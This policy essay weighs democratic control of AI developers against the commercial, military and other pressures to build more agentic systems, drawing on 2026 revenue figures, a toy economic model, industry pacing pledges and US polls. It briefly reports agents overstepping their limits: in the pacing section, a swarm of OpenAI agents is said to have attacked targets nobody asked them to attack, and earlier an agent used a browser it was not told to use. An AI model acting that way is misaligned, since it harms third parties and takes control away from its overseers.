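# Democratic control over AI development as a check on the incentives to build more agentic systems

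## What agentic AI systems are and what democratic control of them would mean

An agentic AI system pursues a goal over many steps with little instruction or human approval along the way. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is barely agentic. A program is much more agentic if, when asked to fix a software fault, it reads the code, writes a repair, tests it and installs it. Most agentic systems run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and companies sell these systems for programming, research and office work. Democratic control over AI development means that the public can set, change or stop what the developers of these systems do, either directly or through institutions that answer to it.

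*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argues that companies and armed forces have strong reasons to build ever more agentic systems, and that the harms would often fall on people with no say in the matter. In one paragraph, it also suggests that democratic control could help counter some of those reasons. People in the field use both "agentic" and "democratic" in several senses, so judging this suggestion requires being clear about which senses are meant.

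### Four traits of agency

Chan and colleagues declined to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four traits, and counted a system as more agentic the more it has of them, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal that its operators or designers set without their spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
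- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long period.

Chan and colleagues use the literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers, combs the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest. The user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant, but Chan and colleagues add in passing that the user is also no longer able to, so the same change that makes the system convenient reduces the user's control.

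In 2023 the only example they could cite was WebGPT, a research system that did this "to some extent". Elicit now sells this capability as an ordinary product. A researcher types a question and gets back a structured report with citations. General-purpose agents have gone much further. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (June 2026), the programmer Willison described giving Claude Fable, made by the AI company Anthropic, a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and a one-sentence instruction to look for the cause in the outside code that the software relied on. Willison then left, and a few minutes later the program had opened a browser window and reached the faulty dialog box. Willison had not told it to use a browser and had been fairly sure that it could not operate one in that way.

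That errand took minutes, but agents can also work for much longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a model took 30 hours to produce a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide for customers who want agents that run indefinitely, "deciding how and when to act across many sessions". Performance is still uneven. OpenAI's own figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, show that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running AI models.

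Chan and colleagues stress that agency in this sense has nothing to do with consciousness and does not shift the blame for harm from people to machines. They also distinguish it from autonomy. A factory robot may work for weeks without an operator, but they do not count it as having agency because it stays inside the factory and affects only the product it is making.

Other scholars divide the concept differently. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, selecting actions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. They treat each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions, and think the higher forms of agency are hard to rank on a single scale. Systems are also hard to rank by the four traits, since Chan and colleagues give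 them no weights. Any rule that applies above a stated level of agency has to settle, for example, whether a system that plans for a week but asks before every action is more agentic than one that plans for a minute and never asks.

Directness of impact is easier to adjust than the other traits because it depends largely on how a company sets up its product. The same model becomes less agentic when the company requires a person to approve each payment or deletion. The public could therefore make systems somewhat less agentic without changing the underlying research.

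### What the 2023 paper proposed

Chan and colleagues make the proposal in section 5.2 of the paper, in two paragraphs of what they call a preliminary discussion. They begin with regulation in general. Limits on compute (the computing power developers use) could slow the growth of agency and leave more time to develop safeguards. Regulators would enforce these limits by tracking usage, but the approach carries serious privacy risks. Society might also agree on an agency threshold and forbid systems above it from working in certain consequential sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice.

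Better democratic control and oversight, they write, "could help to address the incentives" to develop more agentic systems, and they mention two ways to exercise it. One is an "FDA for algorithms", which Tutt proposed in 2017. A public body would scrutinise each system before permitting its deployment, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The other is collective data governance, which would give society at large, and not only developers, a say over how developers use data. State-of-the-art systems need a great deal of training data, so control over data could be a check on what developers build.

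Chan and colleagues offer democratic control as an answer to only one of the five forces they list behind rising agency, economic gain. The other four are military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige, the lack of regulatory barriers, and "emergent agency", which appears as a by-product of general improvements.

The passage also contains no test of the idea. It gives no example of public control changing what a developer chose to build, and no explanation of how a licence or a vote would affect a company's expected profit. It also leaves open whether a public with power over developers would want less agentic systems. A majority might well vote for more agentic ones because they are useful for tasks such as paperwork. An agency like the FDA would not put the public directly in charge either. Officials and scientists make its decisions, and voters influence them only through the legislators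 who define the agency's powers.

### Control, input, oversight and access

Much of the confusion about democratic control comes from the looser term "democratisation". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies used it to mean four different things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. The first three concern access, and only the fourth concerns who decides. Stability AI, for instance, let anyone download and modify its image generator Stable Diffusion, under the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Millions of people could use the model, but this didn't give them a vote on what the company built next.

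Academic use of "democratisation" is no more precise. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of papers on language processing and machine learning, found that 75% of those that used the term stated no goal for it. In the rest, the goal was mostly wider access and use.

Wide access to AI can conflict with democratic control of it. Seger and colleagues observe that if the public preferred to restrict some kind of system, democratic governance would require the restriction, which would reduce access. When wide access undermines control, the damage is harder to repair. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that make the model work) only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later someone had leaked them. The public cannot recall a file by vote once thousands of people have copied it, and anyone who runs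 an agent on their own machine can remove its approval steps.

Democratic input differs from democratic control because the developer or government that collects the public's views remains free to ignore them. In an exercise that Anthropic named Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the principles slightly, trained a research model on them, and used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. The participants had some influence, but the company chose how much. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, explain that such input falls short of control because whoever accepts it has already set the agenda and decided where input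 is welcome. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found similar limits in practice: participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power, and had little lasting effect on the labs. There are intermediate degrees of public control between this kind of consultation and a binding decision.

Public oversight means inspection by bodies that answer to the public, but those bodies may have no power to stop what they find. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the AI systems that their administrations use. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, judged the entries rather scant, with even basic figures on accuracy or fairness missing for many systems. A fuller register would still only provide information, and a resident who wanted a listed system removed would have to turn to a court or an election. Bogiatzis-Gibbons nonetheless treats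 disclosure as a precondition of control, since nobody can contest a system without knowing that it exists.

Democratic control requires, at a minimum, that the public's decisions bind developers. In 2024, an elected parliament and the member states' governments adopted the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI even if customers would pay for them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, writing about the draft, thought it fell short because it let governments continue many routine uses of AI under minimal control and might stop member states from passing stricter laws.

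Bogiatzis-Gibbons's own standard has a "weak" version, which covers only the state's use of AI, and a "strong" version, which extends to private systems and gives the people they affect a part in the decision. Only the strong version could affect a company's reasons for building more agentic products. Even under that version, he would generally have the public regulate which uses are allowed and leave design and production to developers, partly because anyone with coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection can build many kinds of model. That reason is less convincing for the most capable agents, because training a large language model takes so much computing power that, as he says himself, it favours a market of a few big firms. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are therefore closer to the makers of vaccines or nuclear power, his examples of industries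 whose output a public can control more easily. Small firms that build agents on top of downloadable models would be harder for the public to control.

### Why the public should decide, and why it perhaps should not

The most common argument for democratic control is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the principle that the people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it should control it. For agentic systems, that group can be much larger than the customer base. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Landlords were the customers, and tenants who may have paid higher rents as a result had no say in the purchase. Economists call this an external harm because it falls on people other than the developer and its customers.

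A second argument is that companies will put profit ahead of the public interest. Lazar and Pascal expect the two to conflict at many points in AI development, for example over how to source and filter training data, and they expect investors, with their billions, to prevail whatever a company's formal structure. Seger and colleagues compare the danger with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting by BP. But offshore drilling already had a federal regulator in 2010, so the spill is evidence against weak oversight as much as against private decision-making.

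Both arguments rest on better results, but as Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) point out in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, anyone who defends democracy by its outcomes must give it up if another form of governance does better. They prefer to ground it in equal standing: developers who shape people's lives without listening to them dominate them, even when the product is good. In one experiment they discuss, people rated an algorithm's division of goods as fairer once they could talk it over and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may simply have satisfied themselves that the division was already the best available. The suggestion that democratic control would weaken the incentives to build agentic systems is a claim about outcomes, so evidence could refute it, whereas the argument from equal standing would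 hold even if the public chose to make AI more agentic.

An opposing view is that customers, markets or experts decide better. Buyers know their own needs and can take their money elsewhere, and a company that misjudges them loses business faster than a legislature can amend a law. This argument is good where the buyer carries the risk, but it is much weaker for the tenants, who were never buyers of the software.

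Some argue that experts should have control because the public lacks the knowledge to exercise it meaningfully. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that citizens can question experts, decide which values a system should embody and make binding rules without having to choose training data or accuracy measures. According to an essay from Publix, a German media organisation, companies also sometimes present decisions as purely technical when they are really about whose interests count. That seems right for decisions about how much risk to accept, but less so for whether a given safeguard works, since a lay majority has no special insight into that.

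Himmelreich (2022) makes the most direct attack in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. He argues that calls for broader and deeper participation are weakly grounded and morally short-sighted, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources. His objections are to mass participation in many decisions about AI, so they apply more to standing citizens' panels than to a regulator that answers to an elected parliament. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but allow that democratisation may well have drawbacks. Masley, a blogger, raises one possible drawback in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, where he asks whether "democratic" AI would let a majority impose its idea of the good life on everyone else. For example, a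 blind person who relies on an agent to operate websites could lose it because of a vote by people who never needed one.

Turning the 2023 suggestion into a working arrangement therefore takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to understand the incentives to build more agentic systems, because a rule aimed at the wrong incentive changes nothing. The second is to find out what the public wants, which may not be less agency. The third is to find a way to measure agency and make companies report it. Only then can a designer choose sensibly between requiring permission before release, using financial costs and rewards to change what is profitable, and limiting computing power and data. Citizens then need a decision that binds developers, and that decision needs protection from delay, capture by the industry, and abuse by whoever holds power. The design also has to deal with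 rival countries and the military, which could undo what one democracy achieves at home. The last step is to check whether developers are building anything different as a result.

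## Working out which incentives have to change

Chan and colleagues list five drivers of the increasing agency of AI systems. Lawmakers can act directly on two of them, profit and the lack of regulatory barriers, but have less influence over the other three.

### What public decisions can reach

Chan and colleagues give two reasons why a more agentic system should earn more. It is cheaper to use because it needs less human labour to make decisions and spell out procedures. It may also do the job better because it can choose its own method and find solutions that no person would have specified. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that seemed confusing. Public decisions regularly affect this financial incentive, since the law determines what a company may sell and who pays when a product does damage.

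The military incentive to build more agentic systems comes from fear of falling behind. A commander whose weapons wait for human approval may lose to one whose weapons do not, so when one country makes its weapons more agentic, it can push others to do the same. A parliament controls only its own country's forces, so changing this incentive depends largely on dealings between states.

Curiosity and prestige drive researchers, companies and governments. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who feared political misuse but continued his work because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Governments can attach conditions to research grants, but they can't legislate away curiosity. Companies seek prestige partly for profit, because impressive systems attract the best scientists.

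The lack of regulation removes a restraint on developers more than it gives them a motive. Chan and colleagues judged in 2023 that the development of agentic systems was "effectively unregulated", with no clear prospect of change. That is no longer accurate. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, and the commentator Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A government can evidently stop a frontier developer from selling its main product, but this does not show that the public has any say in when it does so.

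Emergent agency is the hardest driver to regulate through rules about what developers intend. Developers trained language models to predict text, and the models turned out to be capable of arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning. Adding "let's think step by step" to a request greatly improved their reasoning, which is useful for long tasks. A rule against designing agentic systems would not cover abilities that nobody designed. But a company still decides how large a model to train, whether to test it, and whether to connect it to a browser or a bank account, and the public can regulate all of those decisions.

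Profit is therefore the sensible place to start. It also strengthens other drivers, because revenue pays for the larger models in which unplanned abilities appear.

### How strong the commercial driver is

Coding agents are the clearest case. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) describes a market that barely existed two years ago and in which two suppliers now hold 70%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning about $2.5 billion a year in February 2026 and more than $14 billion by June. Growth then slowed, and on 10 August the data firm TickerTrends estimated annual revenue at $15.1 billion.

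Anthropic's total run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to a report cited in *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). On that figure, Claude Code would account for a little under a quarter of the total. The true share of agents is probably higher, because Anthropic also sells access to its models to other companies, some of which use them to build agents.

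Anthropic's amended prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 2 November, gives firmer totals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, mainly because the company was buying expensive computing power on short contracts.

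The filing also discloses $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue over the same period would be about $68 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments.

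Bills of this size make it harder for a company to accept a limit on what it sells. An agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question, so agents are an obvious way to use the capacity that Anthropic has promised to pay for. If a rule cut demand for agents, the company would still owe those payments but would have fewer customers to help cover them.

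Companies also build more capable agents to win business from one another. Over the four weeks to 10 August, Anthropic's Claude Code grew by 5.2% and OpenAI's competing product, Codex, grew by 20.8%, according to TickerTrends. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), another Chinese report, put Codex at 20 million weekly users. Companies also compete on price. Anthropic attributed about $600 million of lost revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts on new models and to contract discounts.

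Still, rivalry between these two companies explains only part of their growth. You and Bye add the two companies' run rates together, so that customers switching between them don't count as growth, and find that the total rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Most of that increase must be money that neither company was receiving before. Some of it may have come from other software firms' sales or from wages, so it may not all be new value for society.

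### A model with invented figures

A small model shows why the distinction between new value and captured business matters. The figures in it are invented. A company chooses how agentic to make its product, and *a* stands for the level it picks. Each unit of agency creates new value *b*, which the company collects from its customers, and takes business worth *r* from rivals. Development costs *a*²/2, so every extra unit costs more than the one before. The company earns

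(*b* + *r*)*a* − *a*²/2

while outsiders suffer external harm of *ha*.

At agency level *a*, one more unit of agency brings in *b* + *r* and costs about *a*, so the company stops adding agency when *a* = *b* + *r*. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 4, it stops at a level of 14.

The total for society leaves out business taken from a rival, since the rival loses what the company gains, and counts the harm to outsiders in full. That total is (*b* − *h*)*a* − *a*²/2, which is highest where *a* = *b* − *h*. With *h* = 6, the best level for society is 4. The company chooses 14, which is 10 too high. Competition with rivals accounts for 4 of the excess, and harm that the company doesn't pay for accounts for the other 6. Compared with the product not existing, society is 42 worse off at level 14 and 8 better off at level 4.

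Suppose two such companies compete, and each loses whatever the other captures. The table shows the result when both pick the same level.

| Level both companies choose | Profit of each | Harm to outsiders from each | Net result for society, per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14: each decides alone | 42 | 84 | −42 |
| 10: the two agree between themselves | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 4: best for everyone | 32 | 24 | 8 |

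Both companies would earn more if both held back to 10. But if only one does so, it earns 34 and its rival earns 58, so each is better off at 14 whatever the other does. A binding agreement would solve this arms race problem for the companies, but not for outsiders. The companies have no reason to go below 10, because the remaining harm falls on outsiders and going down to 4 would reduce each company's earnings by 18. Someone representing the outsiders has to ask for that further cut, which is the economic case for giving the public a part in the decision.

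The result assumes that four traits of agency can be combined into one number, that the company collects all the new value it creates, that rivals lose exactly what it captures, and that harm rises in proportion to agency. Catastrophic harm might rise much faster, which would lower the best level of agency. Better safeguards would raise it. If they cut *h* from 6 to 2, the best level would rise from 4 to 8. Revenue figures give some idea of *b* and *r*, but not of *h*.

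### Whether companies can restrain themselves

If the model is right, no company will slow down alone, and an agreement among companies will be fragile and too weak. Events in the autumn of 2026 were a partial test of these predictions.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute. He was newly worried that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the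 first step on its own, but the other two need other companies or states to join in.

Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Agreeing required little of them. Six weeks later, Anthropic filed its first prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) drew two points from it that fit the model closely. Apart from the evaluators, the company would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

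On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training by itself, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

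This is evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which a single company never restrains itself, but it is weak evidence because the company may have given up little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that research and development continued during the delay, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

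Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If the company kept this promise while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges.

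Even a much longer delay would not necessarily make products less agentic. Amodei describes pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models and have outsiders confirm the work. A company could do all of that and then sell an agent that asks for no more human approval than before. In the model's terms, pacing may lower *h*, which is valuable, but it leaves the reward for a higher *a* in place.

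Amodei's broader answer to commercial pressure is a "race to the top", which he explains through recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This would make prestige, one of the five drivers, an incentive for safety. The evidence is the recollection of an executive with an interest in the theory, but the mechanism is believable for practices that job candidates can see and care about. It is less likely to work for a safeguard that makes the product less useful, such as a pause for approval before every payment.

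A company can also write restraint into its governing documents. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the directors. On matters put to stockholders generally, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes. These arrangements let directors weigh harm that a purely profit-seeking firm would ignore, but they don't give the people harmed a vote.

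Agreements between companies also face a legal obstacle. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, and that this would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence of an agreement is largely Amodei's essay and the same-day public replies to it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

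The plaintiffs may fail to prove an agreement, because a favourable reply to an essay falls short of one. The suit still matters here because they object only to private collective restraint, which they call a forbidden "shortcut". They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. If they are right, the law blocks the agreement that would take two companies from 14 to 10. A company could still slow down alone, but that would put it at a disadvantage against its competitors. Companies could also seek a public rule, which competitors could not undercut.

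Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work could begin without one. A waiver looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to the most powerful companies in history, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

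Hawley has good reason to be suspicious, because companies that are allowed to agree to hold back a product might also agree to keep its price up, and in the model both companies earn more when they do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to self-regulation on related grounds. He agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning it, and argues that regulation is what rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Karpf and Amodei largely agree that law is needed. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. It would also let government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

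### Benefits, wary buyers and the price of delay

Outsiders may also gain a great deal, which the model so far leaves out. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and most of the patients those cures would save will never have bought an AI agent. Customers also keep gains that the seller can't collect. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with its predecessor (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

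Let *g* stand for the benefit per unit of agency that the company cannot charge for. The best level for society becomes *b* + *g* − *h*, and the company makes its product too agentic only if *r* + *h* is larger than *g*. With the earlier figures, a *g* of 10 would make the company's choice of 14 the best level for society. If *g* were larger, companies would be making their products less agentic than they should, and the public ought to subsidise them.

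That is a serious objection to any general limit on agency. It is a weaker objection to limits on particular uses, because the benefits and harms may come from different ones. An agent that plans laboratory experiments could speed up the search for a cure, but letting another agent set thousands of rents without a landlord's approval would not.

Another objection is that the market already slows the push toward agentic systems, since nobody wants to buy an agent that fails. In 2023, Chan and colleagues accepted that failures are a barrier but thought it "unfortunately weak" compared with the hype and money behind AI. Sales since then mostly support their view, at least in programming, where companies have spent billions on agents that still fail many complex tasks. Buyers may be more careful elsewhere. Rijo reports that employers spend less than $75 a month on average for each person who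 uses Claude's business version for work other than coding. That could reflect light use, but caution would make sense too, because a programmer can test code before relying on it and a manager has no such test for a negotiation or a hiring decision.

Wary buyers protect only themselves, so public control is still needed. Suppose errors reduce an agent's value to its buyers, so that *b* falls from 10 to 7. The company then picks a level of 11 instead of 14, but the best level for society also falls, from 4 to 1, so the gap is still 10.

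Delaying a useful product also delays its benefits, and Amodei argues that a democracy that declines to build AI may leave it to authoritarian states. He also thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling agents from the weaker models of the time. He believes that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. Both men take the dangers seriously, but they disagree about how long safety research needs and whether rival states would stop.

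The invented figures allow a rough comparison between a complete ban, which yields zero, and no control. With *h* at 6, a ban is better than leaving the company alone, which yields a loss of 42, but worse than the best level, which yields a gain of 8. With *h* at 1, leaving the company alone yields a gain of 28, and a ban is the worst choice. A ban and no control are equal when *h* is 3. Whether a blunt restriction is better than none therefore depends on how much harm agents do to people outside the sale, which is partly a matter of measurement and partly of how much risk those people are willing to bear.

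## Finding out what the public wants

Anyone designing democratic control has to ask people how much risk from AI they will accept, and in return for what. An opinion poll records what people think now, usually with no preparation. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again to estimate what the public would think if it knew more. In a large online dialogue, hundreds or thousands of people answer open questions in their own words and rate one another's answers, which can raise concerns the organisers hadn't thought of. The choice of method matters for AI agents, because polls suggest the public wants to slow down, while deliberation suggests it would accept quite powerful agents on certain conditions.

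### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and 64% held this view, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

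The result depends partly on which answers the pollster offers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* covers a similar question from February 2026, but Pew also let people say they were not sure.

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |

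The share answering "too fast" is almost the same in both surveys, so the majority probably doesn't come from undecided people who had to pick something. The extra answer seems to have been chosen by people who would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slow", although opinion may also have shifted in the seven months between the surveys.

Many Americans want the government to act. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Austin doesn't give the sample size, dates or exact wording. The wording matters a good deal for the second figure, because people who fear losing control of AI and people who only object to a data centre near their home could both have said yes. Local opposition is common,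 with 49% of Americans opposing new data centres in their area and 21% supporting them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a similar majority a year earlier on a narrower question. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations are in place. Of these, 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were not sure. The wording favoured a yes, because it mentioned that some experts had proposed a pause but not that others oppose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll published in September 2026, reports that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. That is consistent with support for a temporary pause, but not with support for a permanent ban.

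Also in September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but "could potentially" includes very unlikely outcomes. A person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand may still be very concerned, and the question doesn't measure what that person would give up to reduce the risk.

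Roser's main aim was to check whether the general gloom about AI comes from the way pollsters phrase their questions. He compared five American surveys from 2026:

- Quinnipiac, 1,397 adults, 19–23 March
- Gallup with Bentley University, 3,270 adults, 4–11 May
- Annenberg, 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July
- Pew, 3,488 adults, 22–28 June
- Ipsos, 2,545 adults, 9–13 October

In every poll, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varied with the question. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, while 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people was more than five to one, up from about two to one when it first asked in 2021, though the 2021 question described AI in slightly different words.

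Roser used only surveys that select people at random, by dialling random telephone numbers or by recruiting panels mostly through letters to random addresses. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, a fifth of the Americans under 30 accepted the claim that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the question to a random sample.

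### How firm these opinions are

Polls count passing thoughts and settled convictions equally. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters that ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Voters of both parties still agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI, but few people would side with the billionaires if a pollster offered them that choice. A legislator could read the poll as evidence that voters want control over AI but won't punish anyone for failing to provide it.

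The same poll was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him a top target. Only half of its respondents said that AI was moving too fast, fewer than in AP-NORC's poll. Different samples or wording may explain the gap, but a sponsor who favours regulation evidently doesn't always get the most alarming number. Sponsors have more influence over which questions a pollster asks and which results reach the headline than over how people answer.

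Questions that force a choice are more informative than lists of priorities. AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately, so the same person could call human control, jobs and economic growth all very important. When Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about the rivalry with China in April 2026, and a majority still preferred stricter regulation (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Austin also cites a Quinnipiac finding that 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

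In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 people with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Respondents were receptive to it, but majorities in both parties favoured five regulatory proposals then before Congress, along with a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

So people still support regulation when presented with at least some counterarguments. But the drawbacks in these questions are remote, such as slower progress or a smaller lead over China. People might answer differently if regulation meant losing a tool they use at work every day.

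AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever that was an option, preferring them to both no regulation and a ban. The institute campaigns for such standards, so some caution is sensible, but CBS's "slow but not stop" finding is consistent with its report. The public would probably not vote to abolish agents.

Americans also disagree about who should be in charge of AI, and wanting more regulation does not mean they trust any particular regulator. Annenberg found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but in AP-NORC's poll 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, and Fox's respondents largely disagreed about who should regulate it. Semafor reported that only 27% of respondents in the Bentley–Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

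### Other countries and online dialogues

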